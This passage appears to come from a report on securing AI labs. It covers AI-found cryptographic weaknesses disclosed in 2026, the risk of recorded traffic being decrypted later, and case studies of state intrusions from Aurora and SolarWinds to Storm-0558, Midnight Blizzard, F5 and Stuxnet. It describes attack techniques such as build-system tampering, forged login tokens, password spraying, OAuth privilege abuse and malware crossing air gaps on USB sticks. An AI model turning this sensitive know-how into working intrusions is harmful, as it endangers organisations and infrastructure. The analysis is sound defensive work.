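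A lab can shrink its list of vulnerabilities by reporting flaws promptly and deleting exploits once it has confirmed a flaw. It could also search more slowly, at the risk that an attacker finds the remaining flaws first. Anthropic has been following the usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to wait 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. The shorter wait puts pressure on maintainers and shortens the time when only the lab and the vendor know about a flaw. If the maintainer hasn't fixed the flaw by the deadline, attackers may learn of it before users can protect themselves.

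Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Outsiders don't know how serious the issues were, so they can't tell how much safer the fixes made the lab or how exposed it had been.

### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

Most of these flaws are programming mistakes that an update can fix. In late 2026, two labs reported weaknesses that are harder to fix because they are in the mathematics of encryption.

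When two computers connect over the internet, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that eavesdroppers cannot work out. The method depends on mathematical problems that would take existing computers far too long to solve. Large quantum computers, which do not exist yet, could solve some of these problems quickly. For this reason, the US standards institute NIST published replacement methods in 2024, known as post-quantum cryptography.

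Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results it had found with unreleased Claude models. One describes a faster quantum method for some of the problems behind the two standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new group of independent cryptographers, explains why the result is only theoretical. The method gains its advantage as the components of a lattice get larger, but the standards keep each component at a fixed size and add more of them for extra security. The attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, against even the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though they are also impractical.

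CIRG expects researchers to improve the method soon but does not know whether that will bring it closer to practical use. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice, while the other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

Rumours had spread over the previous weekend that AI had broken ordinary encryption. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan defended the research, saying that the only way to build trust in cryptography is to try to break it with the best models.

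Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It said these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two assessments are compatible, because information that must stay secret for years can be at risk before anyone has a practical attack, and because a threat to a few systems would not be widespread.

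Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning with Anthropic's lattice papers, but a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA also published guidance that lists several older methods to remove. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken, so the list does not reveal where the weaknesses are.

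On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to publish. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected algorithms or say whether both had found the same weakness. If both had, this would be a collision between two of the best-equipped searchers and would suggest that others could find the weakness too.

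Both labs have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The findings are worth guarding because they can stay useful for longer than a software flaw. A vendor can often patch a program within weeks, but replacing the cryptography in millions of systems takes years. A thief might need only a written description of the method. The US government also holds the findings, and its intelligence agencies could in principle use them against foreign systems that have not switched. The NSA is helping to close that opportunity by calling for a rapid change, but outsiders cannot judge how large it is because the details are undisclosed.

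### Recording encrypted traffic to read it later

A switch to new cryptography protects only the data sent afterwards. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted connection today, including the exchange in which the two computers agree on a key. If the eavesdropper later learns how to break that exchange, they can recover the key and decrypt the rest of the recording. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. It had earlier warned that the danger was particularly severe for information that has to stay secret for a long time.

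The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years until the switch > years until someone can break the old method

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems away from the old cryptography in the first half of 2027, about half a year after their announcement, and to switch critical systems sooner. For a training method that has to stay secret for four years, the switching time and the secrecy period add up to about 4.5 years, so the method is at risk if someone can break the old cryptography before the middle of 2031. No one can say with confidence whether that will happen. AI adds to the uncertainty because it could help find a mathematical way to break the cryptography, without the visible hardware progress that a large quantum computer would require.

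Secrets that take up little space and keep their value are the most exposed. A recorded chat or video call about a training method takes up little space, and a rival could still learn from it years later. Weights are less attractive to an eavesdropper because they are large, they go out of date, and the eavesdropper has to be recording the right connection when the lab moves them. A password recorded today will be useless if the employee has changed it by the time someone can read it.

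A lab should therefore switch its internal chat, video calls and links between offices and data centres first. But a cloud or messaging provider that switches late would still leave the lab's traffic exposed. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call on 2 December, according to Arab News, but that does not commit them to the two labs' timetable. CIRG suggests combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an eavesdropper has to break all of them. This is somewhat slower and more complex, but it protects recorded traffic if one of the new standards turns out to be weak.

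Digital signatures prove who issued a login or a software update. Once an attacker can forge a company's signature, computers that still trust the old signature method may accept malicious software as genuine. Old recordings do not let the attacker change an update that a computer has already installed.

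## How states have broken into large technology companies

Attackers can also get malicious code or fake logins signed without breaking any cryptography. In 2020 Russian spies hid their code in a program that its maker then signed and sent to customers. In 2023 Chinese spies signed their own logins with a key they had stolen from Microsoft. The public record describes only a handful of state intrusions at technology companies in this much detail. The victims kept source code, email and login systems much as AI labs do, so these cases are a better guide to a lab's exposure than attacks on individual phones.

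### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009 Google noticed an intrusion into its internal network. In a blog post on 12 January, *A new approach to China* (2010), the company traced the attack to China and admitted that it had lost intellectual property. The attackers also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora, and The Washington Times (2010) dated its start to the summer of 2009.

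The attackers got in through a zero-day in Internet Explorer, according to a report on the mailing list Information Security News. The victim only had to open a malicious web page. The New York Times later reported that a Google employee in China had clicked on a link in an instant message. The attackers had probably known about the flaw for some time, and Microsoft had known about it since September but had not released a fix.

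From the employee's computer, the attackers reached the machines of developers in California and then a source code repository, where programmers store their code. The New York Times reported that they copied the password system for almost all of Google's services, though apparently no users' passwords. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry into a later attack, the group wanted to know where companies kept their login code, which engineers worked on it, and how they managed the keys behind login cookies. This information would help someone read other people's email but would not be needed to copy Google's products. Google said the attackers had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. In 2013 former US officials told the Washington Post that the attackers had also reached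 a database of surveillance orders, which could have shown China which of its agents the United States was watching.

Google confirmed only theft, so the public record does not establish Aschenbrenner's claim that its source code was altered. McAfee did find that several victims protected their repositories so poorly that an intruder could have changed the code.

Google then rebuilt its internal access over several years in a project called BeyondCorp. Like most companies, it had trusted computers on its office network more than those outside. Under the new design, a checkpoint confirms for every request who the user is, that Google manages the computer, and that the user may use the internal service requested. Google no longer trusts a computer more for being on the office network, so an intruder on one employee's machine can't simply move to the next. Google also made hardware security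 keys compulsory in early 2017, and in 2018 it reported that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, where possible, Google now also keeps a database record of every login credential it issues, a change that mattered in a later case. If someone presents a credential with a valid signature but no matching record, Google can tell that it is forged.

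### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion needs wide access to those networks, which made it an attractive target. The US government blames the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for breaking into SolarWinds. The company has never publicly established how the attackers first got in. They were inside by September 2019, and that autumn they added harmless code to Orion to see whether anyone would notice.

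In February 2020 the attackers planted a program on the computers that SolarWinds used to turn Orion's source code into the finished product. Whenever a build started, the program swapped one source file for a version with a back door, then put the original back. Developers who checked the source code saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the finished software with its genuine certificate. From March onwards, customers installed the back door when they updated Orion.

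SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an update containing the attackers' back door. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had exploited it at only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of the installations. SolarWinds later estimated the total at fewer than 100 customers. The back door waited up to two weeks, then sent the attackers a disguised message identifying the network. They then decided whether breaking in further was worth the risk of exposing the whole operation.

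At some of their chosen victims, the attackers stole the certificate used to sign logins for cloud services. They could then log in as any employee without a password or a second factor. At Microsoft, they read source code and downloaded parts of the code for its cloud and email products. Microsoft said that the account they used could not change any code, and that the security of its products did not depend on keeping their code secret. That reassurance would not apply to an AI lab whose code contained an unpublished training method.

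FireEye, an American security company, discovered the campaign because it was a victim. Government agencies with far larger security budgets had missed it. The attackers had stolen the tools FireEye used to simulate attacks on its clients, as TechRadar's *Trellix confirms data breach* reports. FireEye's staff noticed a second phone registered to the account of an employee, who said it was not his. Their investigation led them to Orion in December 2020, about nine months after the first poisoned update.

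SolarWinds now builds its software in several separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to tamper with every environment in the same way to avoid a mismatch. This protects against a repeat of the attack on the build computers, but it wouldn't catch malicious code that someone had put into the original source.

### Storm-0558

In May 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging webmail login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. A token is a short, digitally signed piece of data that identifies the user. An identity system issues it after checking the user's password, and the mail service then checks the signature instead of the password. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore create a token for any user.

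The key worked because two safeguards failed. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. No alarm warned anyone that the old key was still valid. The key should also have opened only consumer mailboxes, but Microsoft had put its consumer and business keys on one shared list for customers' convenience without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the group could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

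The group used the key against only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The group may have been active before 15 May, but the usual logs went back only 30 days. The key would also have worked for other Microsoft applications, but Microsoft believes the group limited its use of the key to avoid detection.

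The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June through an alert its security staff had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which compared the programs opening its mailboxes with the usual pattern. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway. They needed a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence, and Microsoft could not supply the missing records after the attack because it had never collected them.

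Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected devices, and it took ten days to discover the forged tokens. British investigators made the same assumption and spent two days collecting victims' devices. Between 24 June and 3 July Microsoft revoked the key, replaced others, fixed the software and improved its monitoring. It later made the log available to more customers at no extra charge and moved its signing keys to better-protected systems.

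### How the key was taken

Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break its cryptography. In September 2023 it announced the one it called most probable. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. According to this account, the dump mistakenly included the key, and staff moved the dump to an office network, where the attackers later found it.

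Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the board asked about it several times. Microsoft still thinks that an operational error let the key leave its secure system, but it has no evidence that this happened.

The group had been inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021. It got in through an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the engineer's computer was already compromised when the engineer received a Microsoft login. The intruders copied a login token from the computer, used it to pose as the engineer and looked for documents on identity systems. This is the only other intrusion by the group that Microsoft knows of, so it is plausibly connected to the stolen key. Without logs from the time of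 the theft, nobody can confirm the connection or rule out that the group took other keys.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or revealed the attack. Google, for example, had a database of issued credentials, in which a forged token would have had no entry. The board learned about these controls from the providers themselves, who compete with Microsoft, but Microsoft's failure to retire the key doesn't depend on the comparison.

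Google's researchers also linked the group behind Aurora to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. If they are right, the same group was looking for ways to forge logins in both 2009 and 2023. Google had redesigned its systems after the 2009 attack, and the board criticised Microsoft for not doing enough to modernise its own.

In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Joyce (2024) credited Microsoft with a serious effort since then to replace outdated systems. The board had to rely on Microsoft's cooperation because it could not compel evidence. The US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

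### Midnight Blizzard

In late November 2023, five months after Microsoft revoked the stolen key, the group behind the SolarWinds hack broke into Microsoft again, this time by guessing a password. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard.

The group used password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts so that no account locks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the group made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections. It guessed the password to an old account in a test environment. Microsoft (2024) acknowledged in its guidance for other companies that the account did not require a second login factor.

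In the Midnight Blizzard breach, a test account gave the attackers control of an old application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems, as Cloud Security Alliance's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024) explains. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's data without knowing the user's password. The attackers created more applications and used the old one to grant the new ones permission to read company mailboxes.

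The attackers took emails and attachments from Microsoft's senior executives and its cybersecurity and legal teams. According to its disclosure (Microsoft, 2024), they were at first looking for what the company knew about them. Microsoft's security team noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began.

Microsoft also said in the disclosure that there was no evidence that the group had accessed source code, customer systems or AI systems. Less than two months later, it announced that the group had used passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. A company's first account of an intrusion may therefore miss much of the damage, even if it is accurate when published.

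Alex Stamos, of the security company SentinelOne, blamed Microsoft for not enforcing its own rules and said two-factor authentication could have prevented the password spray, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft’s latest compromise may have been easily avoidable* (2024). SentinelOne competes with Microsoft, but Microsoft's own account supports his criticism. Microsoft had warned its customers in 2021 about password spraying by this group, according to ITPro's *Sneak-and-peek Midnight Blizzard attack highlights “worrying flaws” in Microsoft security processes*.

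Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems even where this disrupted its business. By September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate customer or test environments in its cloud), too many for anyone to have found the dangerous ones by hand.

### F5

The Seattle company F5 makes BIG-IP, which distributes and filters traffic for many large organisations. On 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed attacker had gained long-term access to its systems. It had learned of the breach on 9 August and delayed the announcement at the Justice Department's request, according to The Hacker News (2025).

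Much of what is public about the intrusion comes from unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. In Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025), they say the attackers broke in in late 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the company's own advice to customers. The attackers then moved to the VMware systems on which F5 ran many virtual computers and did almost nothing for more than a year. Because logs are expensive to store, many companies delete them after about a year, so an attacker who waits can outlast the records of the original break-in. The same article attributes the intrusion to Chinese state-backed hackers, an accusation a Chinese official called groundless.

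The attackers took part of BIG-IP's source code, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and technical details of some customers' systems. This gave them, in effect, a small stockpile of unpatched flaws, although F5 said it knew of no critical ones among those it had not yet disclosed, according to NHS Digital. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that outside investigators found no sign that the attackers had altered F5's code or updates. In the SolarWinds attack, by contrast, customers received malicious code.

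The Stack reported that F5 released fixes for more than 40 flaws on the day it announced the breach, two days after replacing its cryptographic keys. The 67-day delay gave F5 time to prepare the fixes, but during that time customers did not know that spies might have descriptions of flaws in their equipment. The US government gave federal agencies a week to install the updates, which can't protect against flaws that the spies later find in the stolen code.

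F5 also tightened access, automated more of its patching and increased monitoring of its development systems. TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack* adds that F5 hired two firms to review its code and worked with CrowdStrike to put intrusion-detection software on BIG-IP, which could also help its customers.

### Stolen logins in 2026

In October 2026 Meta disclosed that hackers had taken source code and the personal data of 1,500 people, mostly its employees in the United States. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* that the hackers used stolen credentials to get into Meta's repositories on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code.

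A month later the German software company SAP confirmed suspicious activity in its own GitHub repositories. The intruders reportedly used employees' stolen tokens to copy and alter source code, according to Kovacs (2026), in *SAP Confirms Cyberattack, Source Code Reportedly Compromised*. Altering the code would be more serious than stealing it because the changes could reach SAP's customers, as changes to SolarWinds' code reached its customers. The attackers are unknown, according to Jones (2026), in *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code*. No one has publicly attributed the Meta case to a state either, so neither case is evidence of what spies did in 2026. But both show that a valid login can still be enough to reach a large company's code.

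Intruders can get such logins through a supplier. They obtained source code from Cisco partly through logins compromised in an attack on Trivy, a tool developers use to check software for flaws, according to Techzine's *Trellix reports data breach following unauthorized access to source code repository*. Trivy needed access to Cisco's software to check it.

### How much depended on rare exploits

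The five cases attributed to states only partly support the idea that states get into well-defended companies mainly with exploits nobody else has. Aschenbrenner's list and the prices of zero-days can give that impression.

| Case and suspected state | Way in | What opened up the rest | What the attackers took | Time before discovery | First to notice | Was a zero-day involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
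| Aurora, China | A web page that attacked Internet Explorer | Poorly protected code repositories | Source code, reportedly including Google's password system | Up to about six months | Google | Yes, but Microsoft already knew of it |
| SolarWinds, Russia | Unknown at SolarWinds; a signed update at its customers | The build computers; forged logins at some customers | Emails, source code and FireEye's tools | About 15 months at SolarWinds, nine after the first poisoned update | FireEye, a customer | Not to enter the customers' networks |
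| Storm-0558, China | A stolen signing key | Software that accepted a consumer key for business mail | Emails, including about 60,000 from the State Department | About a month, perhaps longer; date of the key theft unknown | The State Department, a customer | Yes, but worthless without a key |
| Midnight Blizzard, Russia | A guessed password | An old application with too many rights | Executives' emails, then access to source code | About seven weeks | Microsoft | No |
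| F5, China | F5's own software, left exposed | VMware systems | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | More than a year and a half | Unclear | Not established |

Of these intrusions, only Aurora is known to have begun with a zero-day attack on the victim's computers. The flaw in the Storm-0558 case was also a zero-day, but it lay in how the mail service decided which keys to trust, and attackers needed a signing key to use it. The Midnight Blizzard case is the clearest evidence that spies do not always need rare exploits. The group had earlier tampered with SolarWinds' software, but it got into Microsoft with a method available to amateurs.

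These five cases may understate how often states use zero-days, because they include only attacks that someone discovered, and an attacker with an unknown exploit may leave fewer traces. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used zero-days in at least four products that manage whole networks or large numbers of computers. The group could reach its targets from these systems without moving from machine to machine. It hid behind a changing chain of hacked routers and other devices, kept some of its malicious code only in memory, and in several cases erased or altered logs.

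Companies' own statements can overstate an attacker's skill, because a victim looks less careless if its attacker was brilliant. F5 called its attacker "highly sophisticated", but people F5 had briefed said its staff had ignored the company's own security advice. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the US Senate in 2021 that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the SolarWinds operation. An operation of that size would match RAND's OC5 class, but Microsoft was itself a victim, and no public count supports Smith's estimate.

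The Volt Typhoon attacks also show that hackers often use exploits and stolen logins in the same operation. The group used its zero-days to take over management systems, where it collected credentials. *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers* (Greig, 2026) reports that another Chinese operation, Fire Ant, took over Cisco routers and used them to steal credentials and break into other organisations. An exploit can get a spy into a network, but after that, logging in as an administrator draws less attention than continuing to attack software.

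In most of these cases, the state attackers had plenty of time. The SVR spent months testing whether anyone would notice changes to Orion, and F5's attackers could go a year with almost no activity. A criminal group that needs income would find either difficult. States can also use one theft to prepare the next. *Russian APT Poses as Employee of Hacked Firm* (Arghire, November 2026) describes how the Russian group Star Blizzard used data and identities stolen from one American organisation in late 2025 to deceive and break into another.

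Protection against zero-days will not be enough for an AI lab if an old test account can still reach the systems that hold its code or weights. The lab has to find such accounts, limit what each application can do, and replace signing keys automatically. It also needs to keep logs long enough to trace a patient attacker. The Cyber Safety Review Board advised cloud providers to keep the access records for a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards, and some types of log for ten years or more.

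These measures would have blocked or exposed much of the attack on Microsoft, but they wouldn't have made the attackers give up. Almost as soon as Microsoft revoked the stolen key, Storm-0558 began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes.

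## How isolated networks have been breached

The attackers who breached Microsoft could guess passwords over the internet and return as often as they liked. An air gap prevents this, and malware that still gets onto an isolated computer can't receive instructions from its makers or send them the data it collects.

An isolated computer still depends on people and supplies from outside. Its software needs updates, its parts break, and someone has to carry files in and results out. In factories and power plants, engineers often program the machinery from a Windows laptop that never goes online, and they exchange files with colleagues on memory sticks. Contractors bring laptops that they also use at other customers' sites, and new equipment arrives with software already installed.

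Attackers usually start by infecting a connected computer whose user deals with the isolated network, for example at a supplier. Their malware then has to get onto a memory stick or something else that a person will carry across. Once inside, it has to work without orders, so the attackers must decide in advance what it will look for and do. Stealing information also requires a way to carry it back out, which sabotage doesn't, so sabotage is possible in places where spying would fail.

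### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-documented attack on an isolated site, was an act of sabotage against the plant at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium in thousands of fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges. Press reports widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. Iran's main centrifuge model, the IR-1, was fragile even without an attack. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, said that up to 10% of these centrifuges could fail in a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010).

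In its *Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec offers what it calls speculation about how the attackers prepared. They would have needed plans of the plant's control system, which an insider or an earlier spying program could have supplied, and then had to build a copy of the system to test their code. Symantec estimates that this took about six months and five to ten core developers, besides testers and managers. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) argues that the tests also required working centrifuges filled with uranium gas, since empty ones behave differently. If so, only a state could have prepared the attack.

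The attackers also seem to have known more about Iran's control equipment than the inspectors did. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran never let the IAEA see the equipment closely enough to identify it, yet Stuxnet checked for particular models. So this sabotage probably began with successful spying. In *W32.Duqu*, Symantec's researchers Chien, OMurchu and Falliere later described a spying program nearly identical to Stuxnet. They concluded that the same people, or someone with access to Stuxnet's source code, had written it to prepare for a similar attack.

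### The first version: valves and false readings

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, traces the oldest known version of Stuxnet to November 2007 and its development to November 2005 or earlier. This version spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software for programming industrial controllers (small computers that operate valves and motors). According to Langner, someone had to install it directly on an engineer's computer or pass on a memory stick with an infected project file.

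Stuxnet attacked the valves of the plant's cascades, groups of 164 connected centrifuges. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the control system normally closed its valves so that the others could keep running. Stuxnet closed the valves at both ends of a cascade, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The rising pressure put more strain on the rotors. Langner thinks that Stuxnet also changed the settings of the pressure sensors, so that the valves meant to release excess gas never opened.

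Stuxnet hid the attack by recording 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replaying them in a loop, so the control room screens showed normal operation while the pressure rose. Langner believes the attackers ended each run before many centrifuges broke at once, because they wanted to shorten the machines' lives without making the cause obvious to Iran's engineers.

### The second version: crossing by memory stick

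The next version, which dates from June 2009 at the latest, could copy itself from computer to computer. Langner infers that the attackers had lost whatever direct access they had used before. The attackers planted this version at five organisations with a presence in Iran, in ten infections up to May 2010. In 2014 Kaspersky identified the five, most of them Iranian industrial automation companies. Staff at such companies could plausibly carry Stuxnet into the plant without knowing it.

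Stuxnet could copy itself onto any memory stick plugged into an infected computer. At first it relied on a Windows feature that automatically started programs on removable drives. It also added a second "Open" command to the drive's menu, which ran Stuxnet before showing the files. From March 2010 it instead used specially made shortcut files, which caused Windows to run the malicious code as soon as someone viewed the folder, without clicking on any file. Stuxnet deleted itself from a stick after the stick had infected three computers, which slowed the spread.

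Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days: the shortcut flaw, one in the software for shared printers, and two that gave it full control of a computer on which it was already running. Other people already knew about at least two of them. According to Symantec's timeline, a variant of another malicious program, Zlob, was using the shortcut flaw in November 2008, and the security magazine *Hakin9* published the printer flaw in April 2009. Microsoft fixed both only after Stuxnet became public, so the attack still worked.

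Computers inside the plant were unlikely to have contact with the attackers' servers, so Stuxnet carried all its sabotage code with it. Copies on the same internal network could also update one another. On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the component that the software used to exchange code with the controllers. An engineer who checked a controller's program from that computer would not see Stuxnet's additions.

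### How it changed the centrifuges' speed

The second version attacked the motors instead of the valves. It searched for at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, made by one Finnish and one Iranian company. If it found them, it monitored them for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running at the expected speeds. It then set the target speed to 1,410 revolutions per second for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it set the target to 2 revolutions per second for 50 minutes, then back to 1,064, roughly the IR-1's design speed. The two attacks alternated, with normal operation in between.

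The first order may not have had time to take full effect. Albright and colleagues calculated that the Finnish converters sped up by about 0.35 revolutions per second every second. Starting from the design speed, a centrifuge would have reached

1,064 + 0.3525 × 900 seconds ≈ 1,381 revolutions per second

The rotor's material fails at about 1,400 to 1,432 revolutions per second, so the attack may have stopped just below the speed that would certainly have destroyed it, though vibration could still have broken a rotor at a lower speed. The effect of the order to slow down is less certain. Langner describes centrifuges coming almost to a stop, whereas Albright and colleagues think they may have slowed by fewer than 200 revolutions per second before the attack ended.

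Langner found that Stuxnet replayed false readings only during the valve attack, though many accounts say it also did so while it changed the centrifuges' speeds. During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program. The speeds stored in the controller stopped updating, so a screen connected to it would have kept showing the last normal values. These would have looked right because centrifuges normally spin at a constant speed. Langner points out that staff could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

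VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 60% of them in Iran. Langner thinks contractors carried Stuxnet to their other customers, and that links between company networks spread it abroad. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from a controller onto an engineer's laptop and then the internet, because the controllers held only the sabotage code, which could not infect a laptop.

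The air gap therefore increased the attackers' risk of being caught. Someone had submitted the 2007 version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The second version spread on its own, which helped it reach the plant but also put it on thousands of computers where someone might notice it. Researchers then recognized from its collection of Windows exploits that they had found something unusual. The attackers had no way to recall Stuxnet from infected controllers, even after they lost contact with it in August 2010.

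### The engineer who may have carried it in

In *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He provided information used to develop Stuxnet and later helped bring it into Natanz. The report relied on four intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran’s nuclear program*.

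In January 2024 Modderkolk gave a different account in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, naming the engineer as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked in Dubai. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* adds that van Sabben was married to an Iranian and that his employer served Iran's oil and gas industry. Aksunger's *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (2024) reports that Dutch intelligence recruited him in 2005 and that he installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007. IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet* quotes a Rotterdam researcher who thinks the carrier may have been a memory stick or possibly a water pump.

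The newer investigation drew on 43 people, including Dutch, Israeli and American intelligence personnel, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*. Outsiders can't check most of what these sources say, and the two accounts disagree even on the engineer's nationality. The technical evidence does support a human carrier, since the 2007 version could not spread widely on its own. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in January 2009, about five months before the earliest known sample of the self-copying version. The timing would fit Langner's earlier inference that the attackers had lost their direct access, but it does not prove what van Sabben did.

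If the reports are right, three years passed between the request for Dutch help and the installation. The air gap forced the attackers to find someone with a believable reason to enter the plant, which takes much longer than sending an email. But guards and baggage searches would not necessarily have stopped an engineer who was there to install equipment.

### How much damage Stuxnet did

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who compared successive IAEA reports. In one part of the plant, the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to 6 in November. By early 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades there, and Albright and colleagues concluded that it had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges.

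Normal breakage does not explain this well. At 10% a year, even a plant with all 8,692 of its installed centrifuges running would lose only about 220 in three months. A batch of badly made centrifuges could be the cause, though Albright and colleagues ask why it would have taken so long to fail. The speeds in Stuxnet's code closely match those of the IR-1, but Albright and colleagues found no confirmation that Natanz used the two kinds of converter that Stuxnet looked for. In December 2010 they called the link to Stuxnet possible. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that two months later they were firmer and described the attack's effect as "significant".

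Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. He had reason to play down the damage, but his statement is still useful evidence that an attack reached the machines.

It is harder to show that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when the centrifuges were supposedly breaking, and stayed higher afterwards. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why*. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that Iran may even have benefited. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she says that Iran protected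 its plants more carefully while other countries believed it had suffered a major setback.

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's enrichment program back two years. He thinks the attackers deliberately limited the damage, because Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges and would have recovered from a single mass breakdown in about the same time. But he admits that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause. A two-year setback is hard to reconcile with rising production unless the plant would otherwise have grown much faster. Barzashka accepts that it might have grown faster, but no one can measure this. A loss of about 1,000 centrifuges and some months of slower expansion fit the record better.

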